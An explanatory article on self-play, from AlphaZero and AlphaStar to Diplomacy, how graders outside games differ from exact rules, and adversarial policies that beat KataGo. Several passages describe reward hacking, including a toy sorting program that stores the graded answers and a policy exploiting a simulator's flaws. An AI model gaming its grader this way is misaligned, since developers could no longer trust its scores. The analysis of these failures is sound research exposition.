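# Self-play beyond board games: what changes when opponents and graders are not fixed rules

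## Self-play with exact rules, and the tasks it has been compared to

Self-play trains an AI system on games or tasks in which copies of the system act as its opponents or set its problems. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward that its designers have chosen. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) lists backgammon, Go, chess, poker and Stratego among the games where the method has equalled or exceeded human performance.

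The best-known program of this kind is AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017. It started from random moves in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), without human games to copy, and reached a superhuman level in all three within a day. AI developers now use related methods to train language models to write software, prove theorems and propose scientific designs, and some cite the games as a reason to expect superhuman results in these tasks too. The strength of that argument depends on which features of the games made self-play work.

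### One cycle of AlphaZero training

By 2017, chess programs had been superhuman for two decades, but they relied on knowledge that people had put in by hand. Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, scored a position by adding up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Nobody found features that worked well enough for Go. As *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts, Go programs had to learn instead, at first from databases of human games (AlphaGo) and later from self-play alone (AlphaGo Zero). AlphaZero used the second method without the parts that applied only to Go.

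Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero's training as a loop centred on a neural network. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, written **p**, and a number *v*, which estimates how the game will end on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). A system's policy is the rule by which it chooses its moves or outputs, and the move probabilities are AlphaZero's policy in its rawest form. The network's parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

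Before each move, AlphaZero uses these probabilities to guide a tree search, which explores many possible continuations from the current position. At each step, the search favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the network rates as probable, or that have led to good positions so far. When a continuation reaches the edge of the explored tree, the network estimates the value of the position there, and that estimate counts for or against every move that led to it. The search ends with new move probabilities, **π**, based on how often it tried each move. Because the search looks ahead, **π** is usually better than the network's original probabilities.

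The program picks moves from **π** for both sides until the game is over. Then the rules settle the result, *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Every position in the game now comes with a proposal, an improved proposal and a known outcome, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

As an invented example, suppose the network valued a position at 0.4 and the player to move went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, and it shrinks as *v* moves towards 1. Suppose also that the network gave the position's three legal moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the search gave them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The second term is then about 1.19, and would reach its minimum of about 0.64 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. So the first term pulls the value estimate towards the real result, and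 the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search. The third term only keeps the parameters from growing too large.

The updated network plays the next games. Its first guesses now resemble the moves that the search found in earlier games, so the search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network replaced the best earlier one only if it won more than 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always uses the latest network for self-play.

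Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi champion Elmo after less than two. In 100-game matches after training, it beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72 games. It won 90 games against Elmo and lost eight. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero with three days of training by 60 games to 40. It examined only about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

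*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-player can be both general and strong. That is a fair description of the training method, which used the same settings for all three games except for the amount of random exploration. But each game had its own network, trained from scratch, so the trained players were not general.

### What the games supplied

The formula above is not specific to chess. All the chess knowledge in the loop comes from the rules, and the loop depends on them more than the phrase "no knowledge except the rules" suggests.

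The search can look ahead because the program knows every legal move and exactly what position each one leads to. A sequence of ten moves in the search tree therefore leads to the same position as it would on a real board. If the program's model of the game were slightly wrong, the errors would build up with every move, and the search would tend to favour lines that looked good because of those errors.

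The final score matters even more. In chess and Go, training rewards winning under the rules, which is exactly what the designers want. The final score also limits the harm from the network's own mistakes. The value estimate *v* is often wrong, especially early in training, and a search guided by it will favor positions that it overrates. But the program then plays the game to the end, and if it loses, training lowers the estimate. Errors in the estimate therefore do limited harm as long as the final score is reliable. This correction reaches only the kinds of position that come up in self-play, so good results against copies of the program don't show how much the best possible opponent could gain against it, a quantity game theorists call exploitability.

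Self-play also gives the learner an opponent of about its own strength. A player who always loses to champions or always beats beginners learns little from the results. Against a copy of itself, the learner could win or lose, so each result is informative. Silver and Sutton regard this as essential to going beyond human ability. Any fixed way of generating training data, they argue, soon falls behind a learner that keeps improving.

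Finally, games can be generated in large numbers without human players, a laboratory or waiting for the world to respond. This still took a lot of hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks. Training used about 2.9 billion positions (700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each), counting any repeats, and scoring the games behind them by the rules took almost no computation.

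### Graders, and how other tasks compare

A grader is whatever assigns the score in training or testing. In a game, it can be the rules. Outside games, it has to be something else, such as a suite of software tests, a program that checks proofs, a simulator, or another AI model. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the grader's designer did not intend. For example, if a grader tests a sorting program on five lists, a program that stores the five right answers and prints them gets full marks even though it cannot sort. Training that rewards only the score does not favor a program that can sort over this one, which may be easier to find.

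The table compares the conditions AlphaZero had with those of four other kinds of task. Formal mathematics here means mathematics written in a language exact enough for a program, called a proof checker, to confirm each step.

| | Go | Coding | Formal mathematics | Simulated science | Open-ended writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual grader | The rules | A test suite | A proof checker | A simulator | A person or an AI model |
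| Are moves and their effects known exactly? | Yes | Largely: the code runs and the output is there to inspect, but the system it will join may behave differently | Yes: a step passes the checker or fails | Inside the simulator, yes; in the laboratory, only as far as the simulator is accurate | No: the effect depends on readers |
| Is the score the goal itself? | Yes | No: tests try a sample of the behaviour the user wants | Yes for the formal statement; for the question behind it, only if the translation is faithful | No: a predicted property stands in for a real one | No: the score is an opinion of the text |
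| Does the opposition improve in step? | Yes: it is a copy | Only if someone builds a source of harder problems | Only if someone builds a source of harder statements | Only if someone builds a source of harder targets | A copy can write a rival text, but a judge must still pick the winner |
| Are trials cheap? | Yes | Usually | Usually | Simulations vary widely; real experiments are slow and costly | Text is cheap, careful human reading is not |

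Only Go gets an unqualified yes all the way down. Formal mathematics comes closest to it, and open-ended writing is furthest away.

Some of these shortfalls are more serious than others. Expensive trials limit training and a shortage of suitable problems stalls learning, but a developer can see both happening, and more money may fix them. A score that differs from the goal is worse, because it keeps rising while the system learns something other than what its designers wanted. Inexact knowledge of actions' effects can lead to the same problem. In simulated science, the same software often provides the environment and grades the results, so a system can raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics.

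### The case for carrying the method further, and a doubt about it

The most prominent argument for extending the approach is a 2025 essay by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work and is the first author of the AlphaZero paper, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue for learning from experience in general, with self-play in games as the leading precedent. Language models learn mostly from human text, they write, but high-quality text is running out, and by definition it does not contain new theorems or technologies. They conclude that progress needs data that improves as the learner does, which a system can produce by acting in the world and observing the results.

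Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended problems with seemingly ill-defined rewards. They claim that this move is now possible because agents can operate computers much as people do and because newer training methods work on open-ended reasoning.

Their chief example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker. This is an impressive demonstration that learning from experience can go beyond human data. But AlphaProof belongs in the column of the table nearest to Go, because it had an exact grader and each trial took little compute. Its success is therefore weak evidence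 about tasks that have neither advantage. Their second mathematical example, the Chinese company DeepSeek's work on reasoning in ordinary language, has the same limitation to a lesser degree, since a program can check the final answers to many mathematical problems.

For everything else, the argument rests on what Silver and Sutton call grounded rewards, which are based on the measured consequences of a system's output. They say human raters often judge output before anyone has seen its consequences, which limits performance because a system can't benefit from a strategy whose value its raters don't recognize. A health assistant's grounded reward might combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity; a language tutor's might be the pupil's exam results; a search for stronger materials might use tensile strength calculated by a simulator.

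The objection to human prejudgement is a good one, and Go supports it, because AlphaZero changed how people play partly by making moves that no human had to approve. Grounding the score in a measurement from the world removes the rater's prejudices, but it doesn't narrow the gap between the score and the goal. A tutor can raise a pupil's Spanish exam marks by drilling past papers, and the pupil may still be unable to hold a conversation. The tensile strength from a simulator is a calculation about a material that may not yet exist.

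Silver and Sutton acknowledge this problem and suggest that the reward could come from a neural network that selects and combines signals according to what the user asks for. The user's satisfaction could then correct that network over time. If a system began to maximise the wrong quantity, they argue, signs of human concern would change the reward before much damage was done. They compare this to the way people adjust the targets they set for one another when they notice someone gaming them, and they add that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. The comparison is apt, but it also shows a weakness in the proposal, because people adjust a target when they notice the gaming, and a user who is content with a faulty result will confirm the reward that produced it. The reward network is also another grader that can make errors, and it has no exact rules to check it against, whereas AlphaZero's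 value estimates can be checked against game results determined by the rules of chess.

Real-world testing also takes time. Silver and Sutton point out that trials of a new drug can't be finished overnight, and they count this as a possible safety benefit because it would limit how fast AI could improve itself. It is also a reason to expect slower gains than in chess, where AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish after four hours of training.

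Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on the idea. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion. Its stated aim is superintelligence, and unlike most of its rivals, it is committed to reaching that aim through reinforcement learning. Google Cloud and Ineffable Intelligence's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026) refers to building the world's first "superlearner". Three of the six senior people whose hiring Kahn reports worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II. StarCraft is much messier than chess, but the software still decides who has won. The funding and hires show how seriously investors and researchers take the approach, but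 they are not evidence that it will work on tasks without such a clear way to decide the result.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a more sceptical view of recent progress, though they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They ask how to tell whether AI is beginning to automate AI research. Most tests of this, they observe, use tasks where success is easy to verify, and AI has advanced fast on those tasks. But they see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended research, frontier agents wrote papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected.

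We would expect that if progress follows the quality of the grader, but it falls well short of proof. The results are early, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the work with better models. Besides being graded differently, the open-ended tasks are longer and messier than the others. Silver and Sutton could also fairly reply that a reviewer's verdict is the kind of prejudgement they want to replace, and that the real test of a research paper is what happens when other people build on it, though that can take years for a single paper.

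## What self-play guarantees about opponents it has never met

AlphaZero learned chess by playing only itself, then won its match with Stockfish, a program it had never trained against. Game theory gives a reason self-play can prepare a player for opponents it has never met. The reason applies to two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and to an idealised form of self-play that AlphaZero's training only partly resembles.

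### Equilibrium and exploitability

Let x and y stand for the two players' policies, which may choose moves at random with set probabilities, and let u(x, y) be the first player's average payoff. In a zero-sum game the second player then gets −u(x, y). A best response to y is any policy x that makes u(x, y) as large as possible. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, x* and y*, that are best responses to each other. In a zero-sum game this means that, for every x and every y,

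u(x, y*) ≤ u(x*, y*) ≤ u(x*, y)

The quantity in the middle is the value of the game, v, and it is the same at every equilibrium.

The right-hand inequality is what makes x* safe. Since y* is a best response to x*, an opponent who switches from y* to anything else gains no more than before, and whatever the opponent fails to gain, the first player keeps. So x* earns at least v against everyone. In a game that treats both sides alike, v is zero, and a player using x* cannot lose on average to a champion, a beginner or a program built for the sole purpose of beating it. (Chess gives White the first move, but two players can even that out by swapping colours.)

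Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this. It is the amount by which the best possible opponent can push the player's payoff below the value of the game:

exploitability(x) = v − min_y u(x, y)

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so v is zero. The table gives the opponent's average gain for each reply to a fixed policy.

| Fixed policy | Reply: rock | Reply: paper | Reply: scissors | Exploitability |
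|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| A third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 0.25. The equal mix breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always chooses rock and would lose every round to paper. Equilibrium play guarantees a minimum average result, but it is not designed to get the most out of a weak opponent.

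### How averaging leads to equilibrium

Suppose a learner playing rock-paper-scissors always switches to the best response to its latest version. It starts with rock, moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and repeats this cycle forever. Each new version beats the one before it in every game, and each has an exploitability of 1. A developer who tracked only the win rate against the previous version would see a perfect record even though the learner was making no progress.

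Fictitious play differs only in that each player picks the best reply to the average of all the opponent's past moves. Suppose two identical rock-paper-scissors players start with rock and, when two replies are equally good, pick the one they did not just play. After 12 rounds, each has played rock 4 times, paper 5 times and scissors 3 times. After 120 rounds, the counts are 40, 41 and 39. The best single reply to the whole record is never more than one point ahead in total, so its gain per round falls from 1/12 to 1/120, and each move's share approaches one third.

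The averages can settle only at an equilibrium. Once they barely change, each player is choosing best responses to a nearly constant opponent, so each average is a mixture of best responses to the other, which is the definition of equilibrium. Proving that the averages do approach equilibrium is harder. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1949 as a way for computers to solve games, and that Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it works in every two-player zero-sum game.

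Robinson's theorem applies to the average of all past play. In any single round of the example, each player still commits to one move, which has an exploitability of 1. AlphaZero, by contrast, trains against its latest network and plays its matches with one network. Chess and Go have no hidden information, so they have equilibria that need no randomness, and a single network could in principle play one. But the theorem does not show that training against the latest copy will find one.

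The theorem also sets no limit on how long convergence takes, and it can take very long. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error in fictitious play shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, so that halving it takes four times as many rounds. Daskalakis and Pan refuted a strong form of this in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), using ties that an adversary breaks in the worst way. Wang (2025) refuted the weaker form in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, using a game with ten moves for each player and no ties after the first step. In that game, halving the error takes at least about eight times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) extends the result by showing that the error can shrink as slowly as 1/t raised to an arbitrarily small positive power, again without ties.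 Karlin's rate does hold for a generalised version of rock-paper-scissors, as *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes.

These bounds describe the worst case, and neural networks learn faster because what they learn in one position carries over to similar ones. But no proof covers networks that generalize this way, so the only way to find out how exploitable they are is to try to exploit them.

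*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy through self-play. Diplomacy is a board game of armies and alliances in which all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. In its two-player variant, France against Austria, the exact form of DORA's learning method, which stores a separate value for every position, provably reaches an equilibrium. The practical version approximates those values with neural networks. It scored 87% over 26 games against top human players of the variant. Bakhtin and colleagues then froze DORA and continued training a copy of its networks solely to beat the original. This exploiter won 90.5% of its games against DORA.

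They did not find this especially surprising, because a player who hides information has to balance the probabilities of its own moves, and an exploiter facing a fixed policy doesn't. Still, DORA was far from equilibrium even though it was superhuman and its learning method had a convergence proof.

### Does skill make the cycles disappear?

Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. How much this matters for self-play depends on how common such cycles are in the games people care about.

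Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if every policy v has a rating f(v) and the result between two policies is the difference of their ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a transitive game, a new version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones, so self-play makes steady progress. "Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games" (Balduzzi et al., 2019) proves that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which each policy's wins against some opponents exactly cancel its losses to others. Because of the cyclic part, a new version can beat the last one and still lose to earlier ones, so self-play no longer guarantees progress.

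To see how much harm this does, they used two games with strong cycles. One was Colonel Blotto, in which each player spreads ten coins over three areas and wins an area by putting more coins there. The last agent from ordinary self-play did worse than the populations from three methods that trained new agents against mixtures of older ones. At Blotto, much of the trouble came from discarding the older agents. When they kept every agent that self-play had produced, the collection slightly outperformed two of the three other methods at Blotto, though it still came last in the second game.

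Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) are more hopeful in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They argue that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling at that level. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at the tip, so cycles should matter less as players approach perfect play. Balduzzi and Czarnecki worked on both papers, so this is more a refinement than a dispute.

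The wide middle has been proved for Go, which contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. In the construction, each player places its opening stones on its own half of the board to encode an identity number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a shared table that lists the winner of each pairing, and the designated loser loses on purpose. With 180 points to fill in any order, a player can send about 1,000 bits, enough for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ identities, and the table can specify any cycle among them. No sensible player would use such a policy, so Czarnecki and colleagues place these cycles well below the tip.

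The narrow tip is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from samples of players in nine games, including Connect Four, noughts and crosses and StarCraft II. For most of the games, the sample was about 1,000 players, generated by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random seeds, along with some programs that tried to lose. The groups of players locked in cycles were largest at middling skill and shrank towards the top. In a simulated training run, a small population kept cycling, while one above a critical size nearly always reached the strongest policy. In Blotto, however, the cycles kept growing with skill.

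This is good evidence about players that search programs produce without a particular opponent to beat, but it has much less bearing on a player designed to beat one particular opponent. The exception is StarCraft II, where the players came from the training of AlphaStar, which included agents trained only to beat its main ones. The spinning top appeared there too, but that is one game, and those agents had limited time to find weaknesses. Balduzzi and colleagues had already pointed out the general problem that if you have seen only rock and paper, rock looks plainly inferior until you see scissors. Clear examples of players designed to beat one opponent have since appeared in Go, where some programs beat the superhuman KataGo but lose to most amateurs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, count these as evidence against growing transitivity.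 The spinning top may still be right about typical opponents, but it is not a safe guide to the worst-case opponent.

### Training against a population

If the latest copy is too narrow an opponent, an agent can train against many instead. The best-known attempt is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, a game full of strategies that counter one another. The paper *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the problem as forgetting, because an agent that keeps improving against itself can lose the ability to beat its older versions. DeepMind tried fictitious self-play, which draws opponents evenly from all past versions, and found that it was not enough to produce strong agents.

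Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, identify one reason. Most past versions are easy to beat, so the agent learns nothing from most of the games. Their fix was to choose opponents according to how hard they are to beat. If an agent beats an opponent with probability p, that opponent gets a weight of (1 − p) raised to some power. With a power of 2, an opponent the agent beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, one it beats nine times in ten gets 0.01, and one it always beats gets zero.

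They also added opponents with a different job. The league, as they called the whole population, had 12 agents in training:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, had to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on self-play, 50% on past members of the league, and 15% on old rivals they could no longer beat and past exploiters.
- Three main exploiters played against the main agents and had only to find their weaknesses. Once an exploiter had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or had run out of time, the league kept a frozen copy and reset the exploiter to its starting point.
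- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

All 12 agents started from a network that imitated human games. Their training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

Smaller experiments, on one map with one race, show what the parts contributed. Main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it further to 1824. In a separate comparison of ways to choose opponents, plain self-play reached 1519, close to the mixed method's 1540, while fictitious self-play, the method with a theorem behind it, reached only 1143. But plain self-play forgot how to beat some of its past versions, which its Elo rating barely reflected. Its worst win rate against them averaged 46%, compared with around 70% for the methods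 that kept playing older opponents.

Exploiters therefore helped, and the main agents became harder for the main exploiters to beat as training went on. But this result measures robustness only against exploiters that the league trained, each for a limited time. AlphaStar played humans under anonymous accounts, so its opponents could not study it over many games, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches did not directly measure how exploitable it would be if people played it repeatedly.

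Researchers are still working on how to make a population varied enough. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), a language model writes each policy as a computer program, so the search can jump from one kind of strategy to another instead of adjusting a network by small steps. The best version keeps an archive and adds a new policy only if it is novel or better than its nearest neighbour. In a pursuit game, this version outdid strong human-designed strategies. The archive widens the range of opponents but doesn't guarantee that the dangerous ones are included.

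### More than two players, or shared interests

So far the difficulty has been reaching an equilibrium. In other kinds of game, reaching one is not enough.

Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both get a point if their choices match. Left–left and right–right are both equilibria. A program that trains with its own copy will settle on one of them and score perfectly, but if it is then paired with a partner that settled on the other, both score nothing. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where a player that uses its strategy from any equilibrium gets at least the value of the game against any opponent. The proof of that relied on the opponent's loss being the player's gain, which isn't true in the matching game because both players lose when their choices differ. Fictitious play can fail too, as Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 with a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors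 in which it never reaches an equilibrium.

Full Diplomacy has seven players. The total score is fixed, but any two players can, and usually must, gain together at the expense of the rest. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they cooperate through their moves, and an order to support an ally's attack works only if it matches the attack exactly. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA on this game without human data, then ran games in which one copy of a program played six copies of another. SearchBot, also in the table, is an earlier program that learned from human games. The seven scores in each game add up to 100%, so an even share is about 14.3%.

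| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| A version that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| A version that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

Every outsider that played against six copies of DORA lost badly, so DORA's poor results elsewhere don't mean it is a weak program. The two training runs differed only in their random seed, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate runs probably reach different, incompatible equilibria, all of them far from how humans play. The version in the last two rows learned by nearly the same method but from a human starting point, and it did very well against human-like opponents.

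The follow-up, by Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept human play in view throughout training. Their program, Diplodocus, maximises

u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

where π is its policy, τ is a policy that imitates human players, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another), and λ sets the price of departing from τ. As an invented example, suppose humans play one move 90% of the time and another 10%. Always playing the rare move costs 2.30λ and always playing the common one costs 0.11λ. With λ at 0.1, the rare move has to be worth about 0.22 more in expected score before it pays. With λ at 0.0001, almost any advantage will do. Diplodocus trains on the assumption that players vary in λ, and in most of a real game it uses a very low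 value itself. It therefore expects others to behave roughly like people while it plays to win.

In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six of 62 human participants, the two versions of Diplodocus averaged scores of 27% and 26% and ranked first and third among the 43 players with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. An even share among seven players is about 14%, so DORA was mediocre among humans. With 50 games per program, the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best people. A separate test against a mixed set of programs gives clearer evidence for anchoring. Diplodocus scored 28–29%, DORA scored 13%, and a program that started from human play but was not kept close to it scored only 15%.

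This trouble comes from needing to share conventions with partners who learned theirs elsewhere. Having more than two players does not always cause it. Self-play has worked well in six-player poker, where players gain little from cooperating.

### When there is a grader and no opponent

In most of the coding, mathematics and science tasks that developers now use for training, a policy produces an answer and a grader scores it. This mostly removes non-transitivity, because a fixed score cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A. If g(v) is the score of policy v, the comparison between policies v and w is g(v) − g(w), which is the transitive game of Balduzzi and colleagues with the score as the rating. Cycles can return if the grader compares answers in pairs, or if a second model sets the problems and so becomes an opponent.

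The equilibrium guarantee is also lost when a test suite replaces the opponent, and no other guarantee takes its place. It depended on an opponent that exploits every weakness in the policy. A test suite does not get better at finding bugs when a program passes it, so a high score is evidence about the cases in the suite and similar ones. Developers who want adversaries that search for weaknesses, like AlphaStar's exploiters, have to build them.

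The problem of conventions also arises in tasks like writing code, where it is harder to notice. DORA's strange habits lowered its score when it played with human-like partners, but code that passes every test gets full marks even if no colleague can follow its style, unless the score includes readability. A penalty for drifting from human examples can help here, as it did in Diplomacy, but it also discourages unusual answers that are better.

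A fixed grader can be exploited like a fixed opponent, but here the policy being trained is the exploiter. DORA's exploiter reached 90.5% because DORA did not change while the exploiter learned. Similarly, a policy trained with a fixed grader can learn what that grader accepts. The exploiter's wins over DORA were real wins under the rules of Diplomacy, but if a grader accepts wrong answers, the policy can raise its score by finding more of them.

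After a model is trained and released, its weights stay fixed while users try as many inputs as they like, and some will be looking for failures. A high average score, like DORA's 87% against top human players, does not measure how well a policy will hold up against those users.

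## How weak adversaries beat superhuman Go programs

Hidden orders in Diplomacy help explain why DORA lost so heavily to its exploiter. Go has no hidden information, and its best programs have had far more training than DORA. Even so, Wang and colleagues trained a program that lost to human amateurs but won 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo is an open-source program by David Wu. It learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, with additions that speed up training, such as extra network outputs that predict which player will own each point of the board. Its search is measured in visits, the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that without search, the 2022 network they attacked was about as good as a top-100 European player, and that at 4,096 visits it was much stronger than the best humans.

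In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point they surround. White gets a few extra points for moving second (6.5 in these tests), and the higher score wins.

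### Training the adversary

An adversarial policy is trained only to beat a particular opponent, called the victim. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could submit any position to the victim's network and read the output, as anyone who downloads KataGo can, but they did not use its weights. On the board, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

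The adversary's network started with random weights. In self-play, the learner makes every move, so every move is useful training data. Here the victim, KataGo, made half the moves, and an adversary trained on those would learn to imitate KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the adversary only on its own turns.

The adversary also uses a different tree search. When AlphaZero looks ahead, it uses its own network to predict the other side's replies, which makes sense when the other side is a copy. The adversary's search uses the victim's network instead. Suppose a move loses if the victim finds the one correct reply and wins otherwise, and the victim's network gives that reply a probability of only 5%. An ordinary search would find the reply and reject the move, but the adversary's search gives the move an average value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, on a scale from −1 to +1. The search can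 therefore find moves that work very well against this victim even though they are bad in general.

This prediction is exact only for a victim that plays straight from its network, because a victim that searches will sometimes find a better reply. Wang and colleagues also tried running the victim's full search at each of its turns in the tree, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. Predicting the victim's moves from its network alone was good enough for most of their results.

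The adversary starts as a random network and loses practically every game against KataGo, so at first it has almost no wins to learn from. KataGo's extra outputs help because even a lost game shows which player ended up owning each point. The adversary also played first against an early, weaker version of KataGo, whose developers publish networks from throughout its training. Each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger network. Once it could beat the strongest, it faced that network with more and more search.

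A stronger Go program would also beat KataGo, so a high win rate alone doesn't show that an adversary has found a weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for an adversary that needed much less computation than KataGo and lost to players whom KataGo beats.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It trained for 20.4 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

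The adversary wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. It takes one corner and leaves stones scattered across the area KataGo controls. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with the adversary ahead on points.

This attack works because of how computers score Go. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead, meaning the opponent could capture them at will, and remove them before counting. Computer Go uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board automatically without removing dead stones. An empty area counts for a player only if it borders that player's stones and no others, so one stray enemy stone can cancel a large territory.

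In the invented position below, Black has a wall of 12 stones around 20 empty points in a corner and 29 stray stones elsewhere. White has 40 stones, and the other 260 points are empty and border both colours.

| Way of counting | Black (the adversary) | White (KataGo) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans remove the 29 dead stones first | 12 + 20 = 32 | 40 + 29 + 260 + 6.5 = 335.5 |
| Tromp-Taylor, with every stone left in place | 41 + 20 = 61 | 40 + 6.5 = 46.5 |

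White wins by more than 300 points under human scoring but loses by 14.5 under the computer's scoring. The rules in these tests did remove stray stones from areas that a player had made completely safe, so KataGo could have won by playing on.

KataGo lost by rules it had trained on, though some people dismissed the result because it passed where a sensible human would. Wang and colleagues had turned off all the features that make KataGo follow human customs. The network receives the rules in force as an input, and the rules used in these games were at least as common in its training as any others. The grader in that training was exact, so a faulty score can't explain the mistake. Self-play had evidently not produced enough positions like the one where KataGo passed.

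The pass attack is weak evidence of a deep flaw, though, because it relied on a victim with little or no search. Against a victim using eight visits, the adversary won 15% of games with its usual search and 88% with the expensive version that modelled the victim's search. A simple patch also stopped the attack. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. The patched program was nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it at 2,048 visits each.

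### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure against the patched KataGo. Training the new adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of their estimate for training KataGo, and revealed a different weakness.

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones around some of the adversary's stones. It then fills the empty points around the ring until it can capture the whole group, which decides the game. A human who saw the danger could defend the ring in time. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

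With 600 visits a move, the adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. It did slightly better against the unpatched version, winning 97.3%, so the patch had not caused the weakness. The adversary won 82% of games when KataGo had a million visits and 72% when it had ten million. Those two figures come from only 50 games each, and the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be a very poor result for KataGo, since ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

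The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. Wang and colleagues ran it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where even novices could beat it. This completes a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which the adversary beats the superhuman program, the program beats novices, and novices beat the adversary.

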